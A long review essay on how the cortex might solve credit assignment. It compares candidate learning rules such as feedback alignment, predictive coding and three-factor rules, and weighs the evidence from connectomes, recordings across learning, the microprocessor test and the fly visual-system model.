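Three-factor rules add a third signal to the two factors in a Hebbian rule. When the neurons at both ends of a synapse are active, the synapse keeps a temporary record called an eligibility trace. If a signal such as dopamine then arrives, the weight changes:

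change in weight = r × signal × trace

According to *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), the signal can represent reward, punishment, novelty or surprise. The trace solves one part of credit assignment by letting a late reward affect synapses that were active earlier.

Traces don't identify which synapses helped produce the reward. If 1,000 synapses have a trace when the reward arrives, all 1,000 strengthen, whether or not they helped. The useful ones become stronger than the rest only over many trials, and this gets slower as the network grows. When Lillicrap and his co-authors tried a rule of this kind in 2016, sending the same reward to every neuron, the network learned much more slowly than with feedback alignment. E-prop does better by sending each neuron its own signal. Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks trained with e-prop have learned to recognise speech sounds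 and play two Atari games, though not quite as well as with the standard method.

These categories overlap. In a network whose neurons have realistic curved responses, feedback alignment and backpropagation are both three-factor rules, meaning that each weight change depends on the input, the receiving neuron's activity and a signal from elsewhere. At a single synapse, the two differ only in where the third signal comes from and what information it carries. A researcher who knew exactly how one synapse responds to its three factors would therefore still not know which learning rule the network was using.

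### Narrowing the list by performance

Theorists can discard some candidate learning rules without new brain data. The cortex can evidently learn difficult things, so a rule that can't is a poor explanation of how it learns.

The usual hard test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, Bartunov and colleagues found that target propagation failed on ImageNet and that feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. But methods in which the feedback weights also learn do nearly as well as backpropagation. One of them, Kolen–Pollack learning, applies the same changes to the forward and feedback weights and lets both decay, so that any initial difference between them fades. Its error rate was 23.9%, compared with 23.4% for Weight Mirror, another of these methods, and 22.9% for backpropagation.

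Al Mubasher and Awad checked ten families of learning rules against six of backpropagation's assumptions, and found none that dropped all six and still worked as well as backpropagation on large, varied problems. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* therefore overstates the results when it concludes that several of the proposed algorithms already show effective credit assignment without violating biological constraints.

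Performance is also a less reliable way to choose between learning rules than it seems. Babies don't learn from a million labelled photographs, and a rule that fails in an ordinary image network might succeed with the cortex's architecture and objective. Several rules pass, as with Cannell's test, so success doesn't show which one the brain uses.

### Which measurements would separate the candidates

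Four kinds of measurement could help tell the rules apart. A single connectome shows the wiring at one moment. A connectome with molecular labels also shows each cell's type and which molecules sit at its synapses. Recordings across learning show how activity changes as an animal improves. The most demanding kind tracks changes in individual synapses together with the activity of the neurons they join. The table gives the simplest version of each rule, and supporters could often modify a rule to fit data that contradict the simple version.

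| Candidate | What it predicts | What a connectome could show | The most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backpropagation | Feedback weights match forward weights | Whether reciprocal synapses have matching sizes, if size is a good guide to strength | Synapse changes tracked with activity: does each change equal the neuron's share of the error times the input? |
| Feedback alignment | Feedback weights stay fixed while forward weights come to resemble them | A partial match, which learned feedback could also produce | Synapse changes tracked with activity: do only the forward synapses change? |
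| Predictive coding | Separate neurons signal prediction errors | With molecular labels, two cell types wired in the predicted pattern | Recordings across learning: do the error neurons quieten as predictions improve? |
| Target propagation | Feedback moves neurons towards activity that they later produce without it | Little, since most rivals also need feedback connections | Recordings across learning: does early activity under feedback resemble later activity without it? |
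| Burst-dependent plasticity | Feedback controls bursts, and bursts control learning | With molecular labels, which cells send feedback to the upper dendrites | Synapse changes tracked with activity: do extra bursts strengthen synapses when the overall event rate stays the same? |
| Three-factor rule with a global reward | One signal reaches the whole population and changes only recently active synapses | With molecular labels, whether the synapses have receptors for the signal | Synapse changes tracked with activity: does changing the reward's timing alter which synapses strengthen? |

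A wiring map isn't one of the most direct tests, but it could still eliminate some candidate rules. For instance, if the cells in some area received no feedback on their upper dendrites, the burst-dependent rule couldn't explain how they learn. But finding the feedback would only show that the rule was possible.

Even synapse tracking can leave the source of the third signal unclear, so the best experiment would probably also record from the neurons that send the feedback. Researchers would then have to infer the learning rule from the results, which is hard even in simulated networks where they know the rule.

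### Marblestone's case for collecting a lot at once

Marblestone's main argument for a connectome is efficiency. He told Patel that neuroscientists don't know some of the most basic facts, such as whether prefrontal cortex is wired to auditory cortex in the same way as it is to visual cortex. They could find out through custom experiments, but each takes a long time, and one connectome would answer many such questions at once.

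Most of his examples concern architecture, which a map shows well. But the unknowns depend on one another, so progress on architecture should also help identify the learning rule. Knowing which signals reach a patch of cortex would narrow down its possible objectives. If the objective were known, measuring how synapses change could refute a learning rule, which it couldn't do in the invented example.

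Marblestone also wants more than a wiring diagram. The standard method uses an electron microscope, which shows cell membranes clearly but gives little molecular detail. E11 Bio uses light microscopes, which don't damage the tissue, so researchers can wash it and look at its molecules too. He says a molecularly labelled connectome is not the same as knowing the synaptic weights and is not enough to simulate the neurons. He would therefore add some recordings of activity and train a machine-learning model to predict activity from wiring. This could make a map much more informative, but a model that predicts activity from one snapshot still wouldn't show how the synapses change.

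Theory matters more to his argument than the "data-first" label suggests. He expects a connectome to provide constraints that narrow down a repertoire of algorithms theorists already have. Without such a repertoire, he told Patel, a connectome doesn't really reveal the learning algorithm. Researchers would instead have to simulate something like a zebrafish brain, study its behaviour and invent new concepts to describe it.

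### Does an engineer need the brain's own rule?

Byrnes's distinction between what a circuit does and how its cells do it suggests a reply, which is that engineers need a learning rule that works, whether or not the brain uses it. Weight transport is a problem for living tissue but not for a chip, which can read any weight. If the cortex runs a rough approximation of backpropagation, engineers already have the better version, and finding out which approximation it uses would be interesting biology but have little effect on AGI. Marblestone takes the possibility of such an approximation seriously. In one of the pictures he gave Patel, the brain uses "crappy versions of backprop" to train something like today's large models.

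The reply succeeds if swapping one rule for another makes little difference to the trained model. Some evidence suggests that the choice of rule can matter little, at least for small problems. In the digit test, feedback alignment and backpropagation reached similar accuracy and developed similar feature detectors. But the engineer would still need the right architecture and objective, and Marblestone suspects that the field has neglected the brain's objectives more than anything else.

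The argument fails if the brain's rule can do something useful that the substitute can't. Learning over time may be an example. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards, Marblestone and colleagues said that brains apparently assign credit across time very efficiently, while engineers had no efficient way to do so in recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. This is suggestive, but nobody knows the brain's method, so its efficiency is inferred from how well animals learn. Engineers have also found partial ways around the problem. Al Mubasher and Awad describe newer models that carry a compressed record of a long sequence and train with backpropagation. They still consider credit assignment over time the area where biologically plausible rules have furthest to go.

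The reply could also fail if learning and perception are parts of one process. In predictive coding, the network uses the same settling process to assign credit and to interpret what it sees. Marblestone speculates that any area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. An ordinary network that has learned to fill in a gap at the centre of a picture can't necessarily fill in one on the left. If the cortex's flexibility comes from settling, an engineer who kept the architecture but switched to standard backpropagation might lose that flexibility. Patel asked whether engineers could get it back by training an ordinary network to fill in many more kinds of gap. Marblestone said this might be the way, but it wasn't clear to him.

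Nobody can yet say in advance which of these cases applies. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about safety, that it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain are critical. An engineer could find out by building systems and changing one ingredient at a time, which is much easier in software than in a mouse, but there are many combinations to try. Six learning rules, ten architectures and ten objectives (invented numbers) would give 600 systems. If brain data eliminated half of each list, 75 would remain. The data would then save a great deal of work, but an engineer willing to test all 600 could manage without it.

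New measurements become far more important if the cortex's learning rule isn't among the existing candidates. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues that concepts borrowed from psychology and AI are the wrong ones for the brain, and that researchers should start from the brain and build a new vocabulary. If he is right about learning, searching among the existing candidates won't find the cortex's rule. Marblestone thinks some researchers should take Buzsáki's approach, but he guesses that reverse-engineering the brain with ideas from AI will more or less succeed.

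## Tests of neuroscience methods on systems already understood

Researchers can test the methods of neuroscience on machines people designed and networks they trained, because the right answer is known for those systems, unlike for the cortex. If complete data about a well-understood machine don't lead to an understanding of it, more data about the brain may not be enough either.

### A chip with a complete wiring map

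Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, as if it were an animal's brain. An earlier project had stripped off the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip, which gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. For behaviour, they had it start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each.

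Electrical engineering students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two numbers from small stores called registers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit contains simpler circuits that add single digits, which contain logic gates, which contain transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard analyses would lead them towards this explanation.

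An analysis of the wiring in one region sorted the transistors into types, as connectomics researchers look for cell types. One type stored information between ticks of the chip's clock, and another controlled the registers. These patterns are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of groups doesn't explain how they work together to run a program.

Jonas and Kording then lesioned the chip by jamming its transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,560 of the transistors, all three games failed, for 1,565 it made no difference, and for 186 exactly one game failed. It would be wrong to conclude that some of those 186 are special Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that any program might use.

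Neuroscientists also describe neurons by what makes them fire. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the transistors' firing rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, as neurons in the visual system often are. None of the five they examined closely had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

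In their most ambitious analysis, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they identified the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and knowing that the chip has a clock explains very little about how it computes.

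Other standard measures were no better. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked a lot like brain waves, but they were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions got some connections right, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the effect of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the other registers.

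### How fair the chip test was

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Some methods may therefore work better on brains. A processor reuses the same adder for every program, but brain areas are more specialised, so a neuroscientist can learn more from damage to one of them. But most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of component, few modules and no randomness, and the experimenters could measure or change anything they liked.

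The claim in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" to have had unlimited data is only partly true. Jonas and Kording recorded everything the chip did, but only while it started three games. They say the lesions would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Someone who ran a program that only added, and varied the numbers, would have had a good chance of finding the adder. So the study is good evidence against relying on a complete recording of complicated behaviour, but much weaker evidence against well-chosen experiments.

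"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also gives some support to the theory-first view. Jonas and Kording thought better theories were the most obvious thing that would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They expected this approach to work on the brain only if the brain is fairly simple, because otherwise researchers may keep guessing and testing models without ever reaching the right one.

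The 6502 doesn't learn, which is the largest gap between this test and the question about AGI. Jonas and Kording were trying to explain a finished machine, which is more like explaining a trained model than finding a learning algorithm. They remark that trained artificial networks are also hard to understand, and suspect this is bad news for understanding the brain. But engineers know how they trained those networks, and neuroscientists could likewise find out how the cortex learns without being able to explain an adult cortex.

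### Recovering a hidden learning rule

A more relevant test is to train artificial networks by known rules, hide the rules, and try to work out from measurements which rule each network used. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi et al., 2020) did this with 1,056 networks and four rules. Two were forms of backpropagation. One adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous ones, and the other, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight during training. The remaining two were feedback alignment and information alignment, the second of which also trains the feedback weights.

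While the networks trained, the researchers collected summary statistics for each layer, such as the average or median of its weights, of its units' activity ("activations"), or of the immediate changes in its activity caused by learning. They then trained simple classifiers on the statistics from some of the networks, labeled with the correct rule, and used the classifiers to identify the rule for the other networks.

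With any of the three kinds of measurement, the classifiers did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. They still worked on architectures that were missing from their training examples, and they didn't require the network's objective to be specified. This is encouraging because Marblestone worried that nobody could identify the cortex's learning rule without also knowing its objective and architecture. In these simulations, at least, the rules could be recognised across many combinations of the two.

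Repeated measurements can distinguish learning rules that produce the same final weight. In the toy network from the first section, the weight's first three values were 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352 under the error-correcting rule and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under the cruder one, so three early measurements would be enough to tell which rule was used.

Neural recordings are noisy and incomplete, so Nayebi and his co-authors also added noise and hid some of the units. Activations held up better than weights as the data got worse, although they hadn't been the most informative measurement under perfect conditions. The researchers concluded that recordings of several hundred neurons, taken at wide intervals during learning, might be a good basis for identifying the learning rule. If this carries over to brains, neuroscientists may not need to track every synapse.

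The result may not carry over to real brains. NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' comments on the submitted draft. The referees liked the idea but pointed out that none of the rules was Hebbian, and one argued that Adam and momentum differ only in their learning rates. The same referee suspected that the classifiers might partly be detecting how well each network performed, and noted that animals start life with an inherited brain, whereas the networks started with random weights. Another observed that adult animals have already learned to see, so a real experiment would need a task that was new to them. The final version addresses some of these points.

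The classifiers would also be hard to apply to brains. Researchers trained them on hundreds of networks whose learning rules they had chosen, but nobody has a collection of brains with known learning rules. Neuroscientists would have to train a classifier on artificial networks and hope that learning rules leave the same traces in brains. And a classifier trained to recognize four rules will pick one of those four even if the brain uses a fifth.

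Recordings made after learning has finished are much less helpful. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares human brain scans with networks that share one architecture but were trained with four different learning rules, and with an untrained network. In the high-resolution comparison, the untrained network resembled the primary visual cortex (V1) more closely than the one trained by backpropagation. A good match to V1 can evidently come from the architecture alone, so it is weak evidence of how the cortex learned.

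### Designing an experiment to separate two rules

Experimenters can learn more by controlling how neurons affect behaviour than by only watching. In a brain–machine interface, electrodes record from neurons, and a decoder chosen by the experimenter converts their activity into an output such as cursor movement. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses simulations of this set-up to separate supervised learning, which corrects errors, from reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever brought reward.

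Suppose the decoder moves the cursor to the right by 2 × (activity of neuron 1) − 1 × (activity of neuron 2), and the task is to move it further right. Reinforcement learning tries small random changes and keeps those that help, so on average neuron 1 becomes more active and neuron 2 less. Supervised learning has to rely on the brain's estimate of how each neuron moves the cursor. If that estimate is wrong, say with weights of 1 and 0.5 instead of 2 and −1, both neurons become more active at first. To see which prediction fits better, the experimenter subtracts average activity in early trials from average activity in late trials and, in this example, checks whether neuron 2 became more or less active.

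In simulated networks, the comparison identified the correct type of learning whenever the brain's estimate of the decoder differed enough from the real one. If the estimate is accurate, the two predictions are the same and the test can't distinguish the types of learning. Experimenters could create a difference by letting an animal practise with one decoder and then switching to another. This would need only a modest number of neurons, but someone has to think of the experiment and work out in advance what each type of learning would do.

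### Fitting a rule to the data

Other researchers avoid choosing from a fixed list of rules. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, start from a general formula with adjustable coefficients. If x is the input to a synapse, y is the receiving neuron's output and w is the current weight, the formula might begin:

change in w = c₁xy + c₂y²w + c₃x + c₄y + …

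Allowing x, y and w to appear to the power of 0, 1 or 2 gives 27 possible terms. A plain Hebbian rule uses only the xy term. Oja's rule, which keeps Hebbian weights from growing without limit, is:

change in w = r(xy − y²w)

A successful fit to data from Oja's rule would therefore find that 25 of the coefficients are close to zero. The method works as follows:

1. Guess the coefficients and simulate learning from beginning to end.
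2. Compare the simulated neural activity, or the simulated choices, with the real data.
3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

In simulations, Mehta and his co-authors recovered Oja's rule and more complicated rules that depend on reward. When they fitted rules to the choices of real fruit flies learning from reward, including active forgetting improved the predictions. Their method goes beyond the classifiers because nobody had to propose the exact rule beforehand.

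But the researcher still has to decide which quantities the formula may contain. If the cortex's rule depends on the fraction of spikes that come in bursts, a formula made of x, y and w can't express it. The researcher also has to choose an architecture for the simulation, which requires a strong assumption about the cortex. And *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review, warns that synaptic change is better established than its link to learning. Some learning may use other mechanisms, and then even a correct rule for synapses would leave part of the algorithm unexplained.

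### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Researchers can't check their conclusions about a real nervous system against a known right answer, but they have much more complete data on two nervous systems than on the cortex. The first is that of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and their wiring has been available since 1986, but neuroscientists still can't fully explain how they produce the worm's behaviour.

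The worm's wiring map has been useful. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a paper mainly about fruit flies, describes a mathematical analysis of the worm's wiring that recovered several known circuits. This is a good check on the method, but recovering a known circuit is easier than explaining an unknown one. Other researchers have used the wiring to constrain models of the worm's whole brain. They also had to fit these models to recordings of neural activity, because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs.

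Researchers studying the worm have often tried to explain the whole animal. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes considers this far harder than explaining one identifiable set of behaviours.

### Wiring and a task in the fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, chose a narrower target. They wanted to predict how neurons in a fruit fly's visual system respond to light and movement, without using any recordings of those neurons. They did this in four steps:

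1. They built a network with the fly's own wiring, comprising 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.
2. They left unknown how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.
3. They trained the network, by backpropagation, to detect motion in film clips, adjusting only these unknown quantities.
4. They compared the activity of the trained network's neurons with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

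Training was manageable because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times across the eye. Neurons of the same type could share parameters, so the model had only 734 adjustable parameters. Without the wiring map, it would have had well over a million.

The predictions were largely accurate. Earlier experiments had established whether 32 types of cell respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells feeding into them don't. They made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes for Tm4 cells.

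Lappalainen and his co-authors then removed parts of the information to find out which parts mattered:

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether a cell detects direction | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training on motion | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, but random settings instead of training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Training, with cell-to-cell wiring but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
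| Training, with only the connections between cell types | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The models in all but the last row also had the sign of each synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. This is partly molecular information that an ordinary wiring map lacks.

Even wiring and training together didn't always give a single answer. The researchers trained 50 versions of the full model, which disagreed about a cell type called T4c. Some predicted that it prefers upward motion, some downward and some neither. The upward group was correct and had the lowest average error on the motion task, but its error was only slightly lower than the downward group's (5.297 compared with 5.316). One recording from a real T4c cell would have shown which group was right. It would also have corrected the predictions for two other cell types, because the models that were right about T4c were right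 about those as well.

The fly model also provides evidence on the old dispute about motion detection, which the 2017 wiring map reportedly failed to resolve. One theory, from work on a weevil, relies on strengthening the response to motion in the preferred direction. The other, from work on rabbits, relies on suppressing the response to motion in the opposite direction. The simulated T4 and T5 cells showed suppression without strengthening, matching voltage recordings from real flies. This result is closer to the rabbit theory, but it covers only two cell types and doesn't show that the theory is correct for every motion-detecting circuit.

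### Why the fly model did better

The fly modellers knew at least one of the circuit's functions, whereas a comparable model of the whole worm would have to be trained on everything the worm does. The fly's repeated circuitry helped too. The model has about 700 neurons for every cell type, but the worm's 302 neurons fall into 118 classes, fewer than three per class, so sharing settings within a class would reduce the number of settings to fit by much less. The fly team also knew which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and could check their results against many published recordings.

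Sparse wiring probably helped as well. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks, where they could compare each reconstruction with the original. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used each one's wiring map to build a copy with the same connections and trained it on the same task. When the originals had 10% of all possible connections, activity in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with activity in the originals. At 80%, the correlation was 0.38. When the map also included rough estimates of connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

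This is encouraging for the data-first view, because brain wiring is sparse, so a map of the cortex might constrain its activity more than sceptics expect. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) goes further and uses fly wiring to predict that six little-understood cell types help to detect shapes. These predictions are specific enough for experiments to disprove, but they have not yet been tested.

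Neither study identifies a learning rule. Lappalainen et al. used backpropagation to find plausible settings for the neurons, but did not suggest that flies learn to see that way.

### Data and hypotheses for the cortex

These tests suggest that research on the cortex lacks both data and hypotheses, but they don't support collecting every kind of data. Jonas and Kording had a complete map and complete recordings, but no good idea of what to look for. The learning-rule simulations began with good hypotheses and required recordings of activity during learning. A larger map of an adult cortex would provide neither hypotheses nor recordings of that kind.

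Researchers disagree about how badly neuroscience lacks hypotheses about the cortex. O'Reilly argues that theory has effectively narrowed the candidates to error backpropagation, because decades of research have found nothing else as powerful. He still says more experiments are essential for deciding how the cortex implements it. If he is right, neuroscience already has the candidate hypotheses and mostly lacks the right recordings.

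Nobody can specify the cortex's objective as precisely as Lappalainen's team could specify motion detection. But researchers could train several models with the same cortical wiring, each on a different proposed objective, and see which one best predicts recordings of real brain activity. That would make a map of the cortex much more useful than Byrnes expects, provided one of the proposed objectives is close to the truth.

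## What brain maps and recordings have shown about learning so far

Two very large mouse brain datasets released in 2025 have so far revealed more about the wiring and activity of an adult brain than about how that brain learned. Most recent evidence about learning rules comes from much smaller experiments, in which researchers watched or altered neurons while an animal was learning.

### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

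In 1979 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said neuroscientists could not hope to have, for example, the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published what they call a first draft of such a dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The dataset, MICrONS, covers a 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm block of one mouse's visual cortex, including part of the primary visual cortex and parts of three neighbouring higher visual areas.

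Three institutions did the main work in turn:

1. At Baylor College of Medicine, researchers recorded from an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched film clips and artificial patterns. They used calcium imaging, in which a protein inside the neurons glows more brightly when they fire.
2. At the Allen Institute, a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick. People supervised it around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it could ruin several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then spent about six months photographing the slices.
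3. At Princeton, software traced the cells from slice to slice, and people corrected its mistakes.

The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. The software traces dendrites accurately but is less reliable on axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. By September 2024, after more than a million corrections, proofreaders had worked on the axons of 1,433 neurons, less than 2% of the 84,035 neurons that the software and proofreaders had separated. So for most synapses, researchers know which neuron receives the signal but can't be confident which neuron sends it.

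Researchers using the map have found that many types of neuron, both excitatory and inhibitory, connect selectively to particular types of cell. They have also found that the mix of excitatory neurons differs even between neighbouring visual areas, which bears on cortical uniformity. But a different mix of cells could easily be one of the "settings" that Byrnes allows for, and the map doesn't show whether the areas learn by different rules.

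Bae and colleagues also describe a difference between mice and flies. A cell type in a fly often consists of a few neurons that do much the same thing in every individual, so a map of one fly helps people who study other flies. A single type in the mouse cortex covers a huge number of neurons that respond to different things, so knowing which types connect to which is not enough to explain what a particular neuron does. This will make it harder to repeat in mice the success of the fly vision model, which relied on neurons of one type sharing their settings. It is less of a problem for someone who wants the learning algorithm, because the wiring between types is probably part of the architecture, and at least some of the variation within a type presumably comes from experience.

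The map is also too small to answer Marblestone's question of whether prefrontal cortex is wired to auditory cortex the same way it is wired to visual cortex. When Bae and colleagues published, no electron-microscope dataset contained a complete area of a mammal's brain.

### Neurons that respond alike

The MICrONS result most relevant to learning comes from Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They asked whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. For each of 148 neurons with proofread axons, they looked at three groups of other neurons:

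- neurons that received a synapse from the axon
- neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon but received no synapse
- neurons in the same region that the axon never came close to.

The near misses serve as a control because they were close enough to connect but didn't. To measure similarity, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate the recorded neurons, then compared how the simulated neurons responded to 250 new film clips. Responses were most similar between connected neurons, less similar between near misses, and least similar between neurons that were never close. The pattern held within and between brain areas, including for feedback connections.

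They then separated what a neuron responds to from where in the mouse's field of view it responds. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. Once an axon and a dendrite were close together, a synapse was more likely if the two neurons responded to similar features, but generally not if they only responded to the same part of the field of view.

Hebbian learning would produce this pattern, since it strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Synapses between similar neurons also tended to be larger, which Ding and colleagues describe as consistent with a Hebbian mechanism. However, the correlation is only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size.

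A test in the same paper poses a more serious problem for the Hebbian interpretation. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. The network had no Hebbian rule, but its similar units also became more strongly connected, to about the same degree as in the mouse. It also reproduced a subtler pattern, in which neurons that share an input resemble one another more than the basic preference would predict. So the wiring preference doesn't help decide between Hebbian learning and error correction. The preference may also arise partly from cues that guide axons during development, or from connections making the neurons they join respond more alike.

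### What else a snapshot could reveal

Other features of a static map might be better evidence of how synapses learn. Suppose two neurons are joined by two synapses, one near the receiving cell's body and one on its upper dendrites. If the learning rule depends only on how active the two neurons are, both synapses receive the same updates and should end up similar in size if they started out similar. A consistent difference in size would suggest that a synapse's location affects how it learns. This test is imperfect because nobody knows when the synapses formed or how large they were at first, but MICrONS contains many pairs of neurons joined by more than one synapse.

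Exact backpropagation predicts that forward and feedback connections match. Checking this requires completely reconstructed axons running in both directions, which are scarce. One analysis by Ding and colleagues included 17 neurons that sent axons from the primary visual cortex to higher areas and 38 that sent them the other way. More proofreading of the existing map would help, and it wouldn't require mapping another mouse.

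Researchers have not yet read out what an animal has learned. In September 2025, Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* advertised a journal club built around a challenge to decode a "non-trivial memory" from a static map of synapses. Anyone who succeeded could read part of what the brain had learned, but would still have to find out how the brain learned it.

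### Recordings from across the mouse brain

The second large dataset, from the International Brain Laboratory, records activity rather than wiring. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plans of this collaboration of neuroscience groups. Its members wanted many laboratories to record from mice doing one standard task, and to use theory to uncover the computations behind a decision. Earlier results had been hard to combine because each laboratory chose its own task, brain regions and analysis.

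*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reported the recordings. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice to turn a small wheel with their front paws. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by moving it to the centre. On some trials the pattern was too faint to see, but the mice could still do better than chance because for long stretches it was four times as likely to be on one side as on the other. They chose correctly on 58.7% of these invisible trials and 81.4% of trials overall.

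The researchers inserted 699 probes, each with many recording sites, into 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 "units", many of which mix the signals of several neurons. Strict checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about 0.1% of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

Different kinds of information spread to very different extents:

- **The side of the pattern.** Only 0.5% of neurons responded differently to left and right in the first tenth of a second, after the researchers had controlled for the mouse's choice. Even in visual cortex the figure was no more than about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there respond to other parts of the screen.
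- **The choice.** In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the researchers could predict which way the mouse would turn it from activity in many regions. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and thalamus, and there were weaker ones in several areas of cortex.
- **Movement and reward.** Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

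The International Brain Laboratory's announcement, *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025), presented this as a challenge to the traditional hierarchical view of the brain. That is a fair reading of the choice signals, but the visual signals seem to fit the traditional view better. They reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, two further visual areas after 57 and 78, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 or more.

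For learning, the most interesting finding is the widespread response to reward. A three-factor rule with a global reward requires a signal that reaches most of the brain, and these recordings are compatible with such a signal. They are far from proof, because nobody measured whether the signal changed any synapses, and a mouse that receives water also licks and moves, which may account for some of the response. Similarly, a choice signal in a region does not show that the region helps to make the choice. Meshulam and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers silenced regions whose activity seemed relevant, and the animals behaved much as before.

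The main limitation is that the mice had already learned the task. They did adjust within about five to ten trials when the more likely side changed, but a trained network can do that by updating its activity, without changing any weights. More recently, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two new probes to record from 3,072 sites at once in more than 20 brain regions, but their mice had also already been trained, to produce complex sequences of licks. The new probes would be well suited to recording an animal as it learns, which would better test the candidate rules.

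### Learning a place in a few seconds

The hippocampus is essential for remembering places and events. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In 2017 Bittner, Magee and colleagues reported that a hippocampal neuron can become a place cell almost at once. They recorded from single neurons while mice ran along a belt, and sometimes injected current to trigger a plateau potential, a large electrical event in the dendrites that lasts a fraction of a second. After one or a few plateaus, the neuron began to fire whenever the mouse returned to about the same position.

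The inputs that became stronger included some that had been active seconds before or after the plateau. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity, because behaviour unfolds over seconds. In classic Hebbian experiments, the neurons at both ends of a synapse had to fire within tens of milliseconds of each other for the synapse to change. At an illustrative speed of 20 centimetres per second, a mouse covers 4 millimetres of the belt in 20 milliseconds and 60 centimetres in 3 seconds.

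This is strong evidence against the idea that the hippocampus relies only on the classic Hebbian rule. It fits a three-factor rule better, with the plateau as the third signal and an eligibility trace that lasts for seconds. But the simplest version of that rule doesn't explain why inputs that arrive after the plateau also strengthen, because an ordinary trace marks only synapses that were active before the signal. The plateau also happens in one neuron, whereas the simplest version uses a global reward signal that reaches all of them.

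Because the experimenters triggered these plateaus themselves, they could show that plateaus cause the change, but this part of the experiment doesn't show what normally triggers a plateau or whether a plateau carries anything like an error. Theorists had proposed eligibility traces long before, but they could not have worked out from theory alone which neurons use these traces or how long the traces last. The hippocampus may also learn differently from the rest of the cortex.

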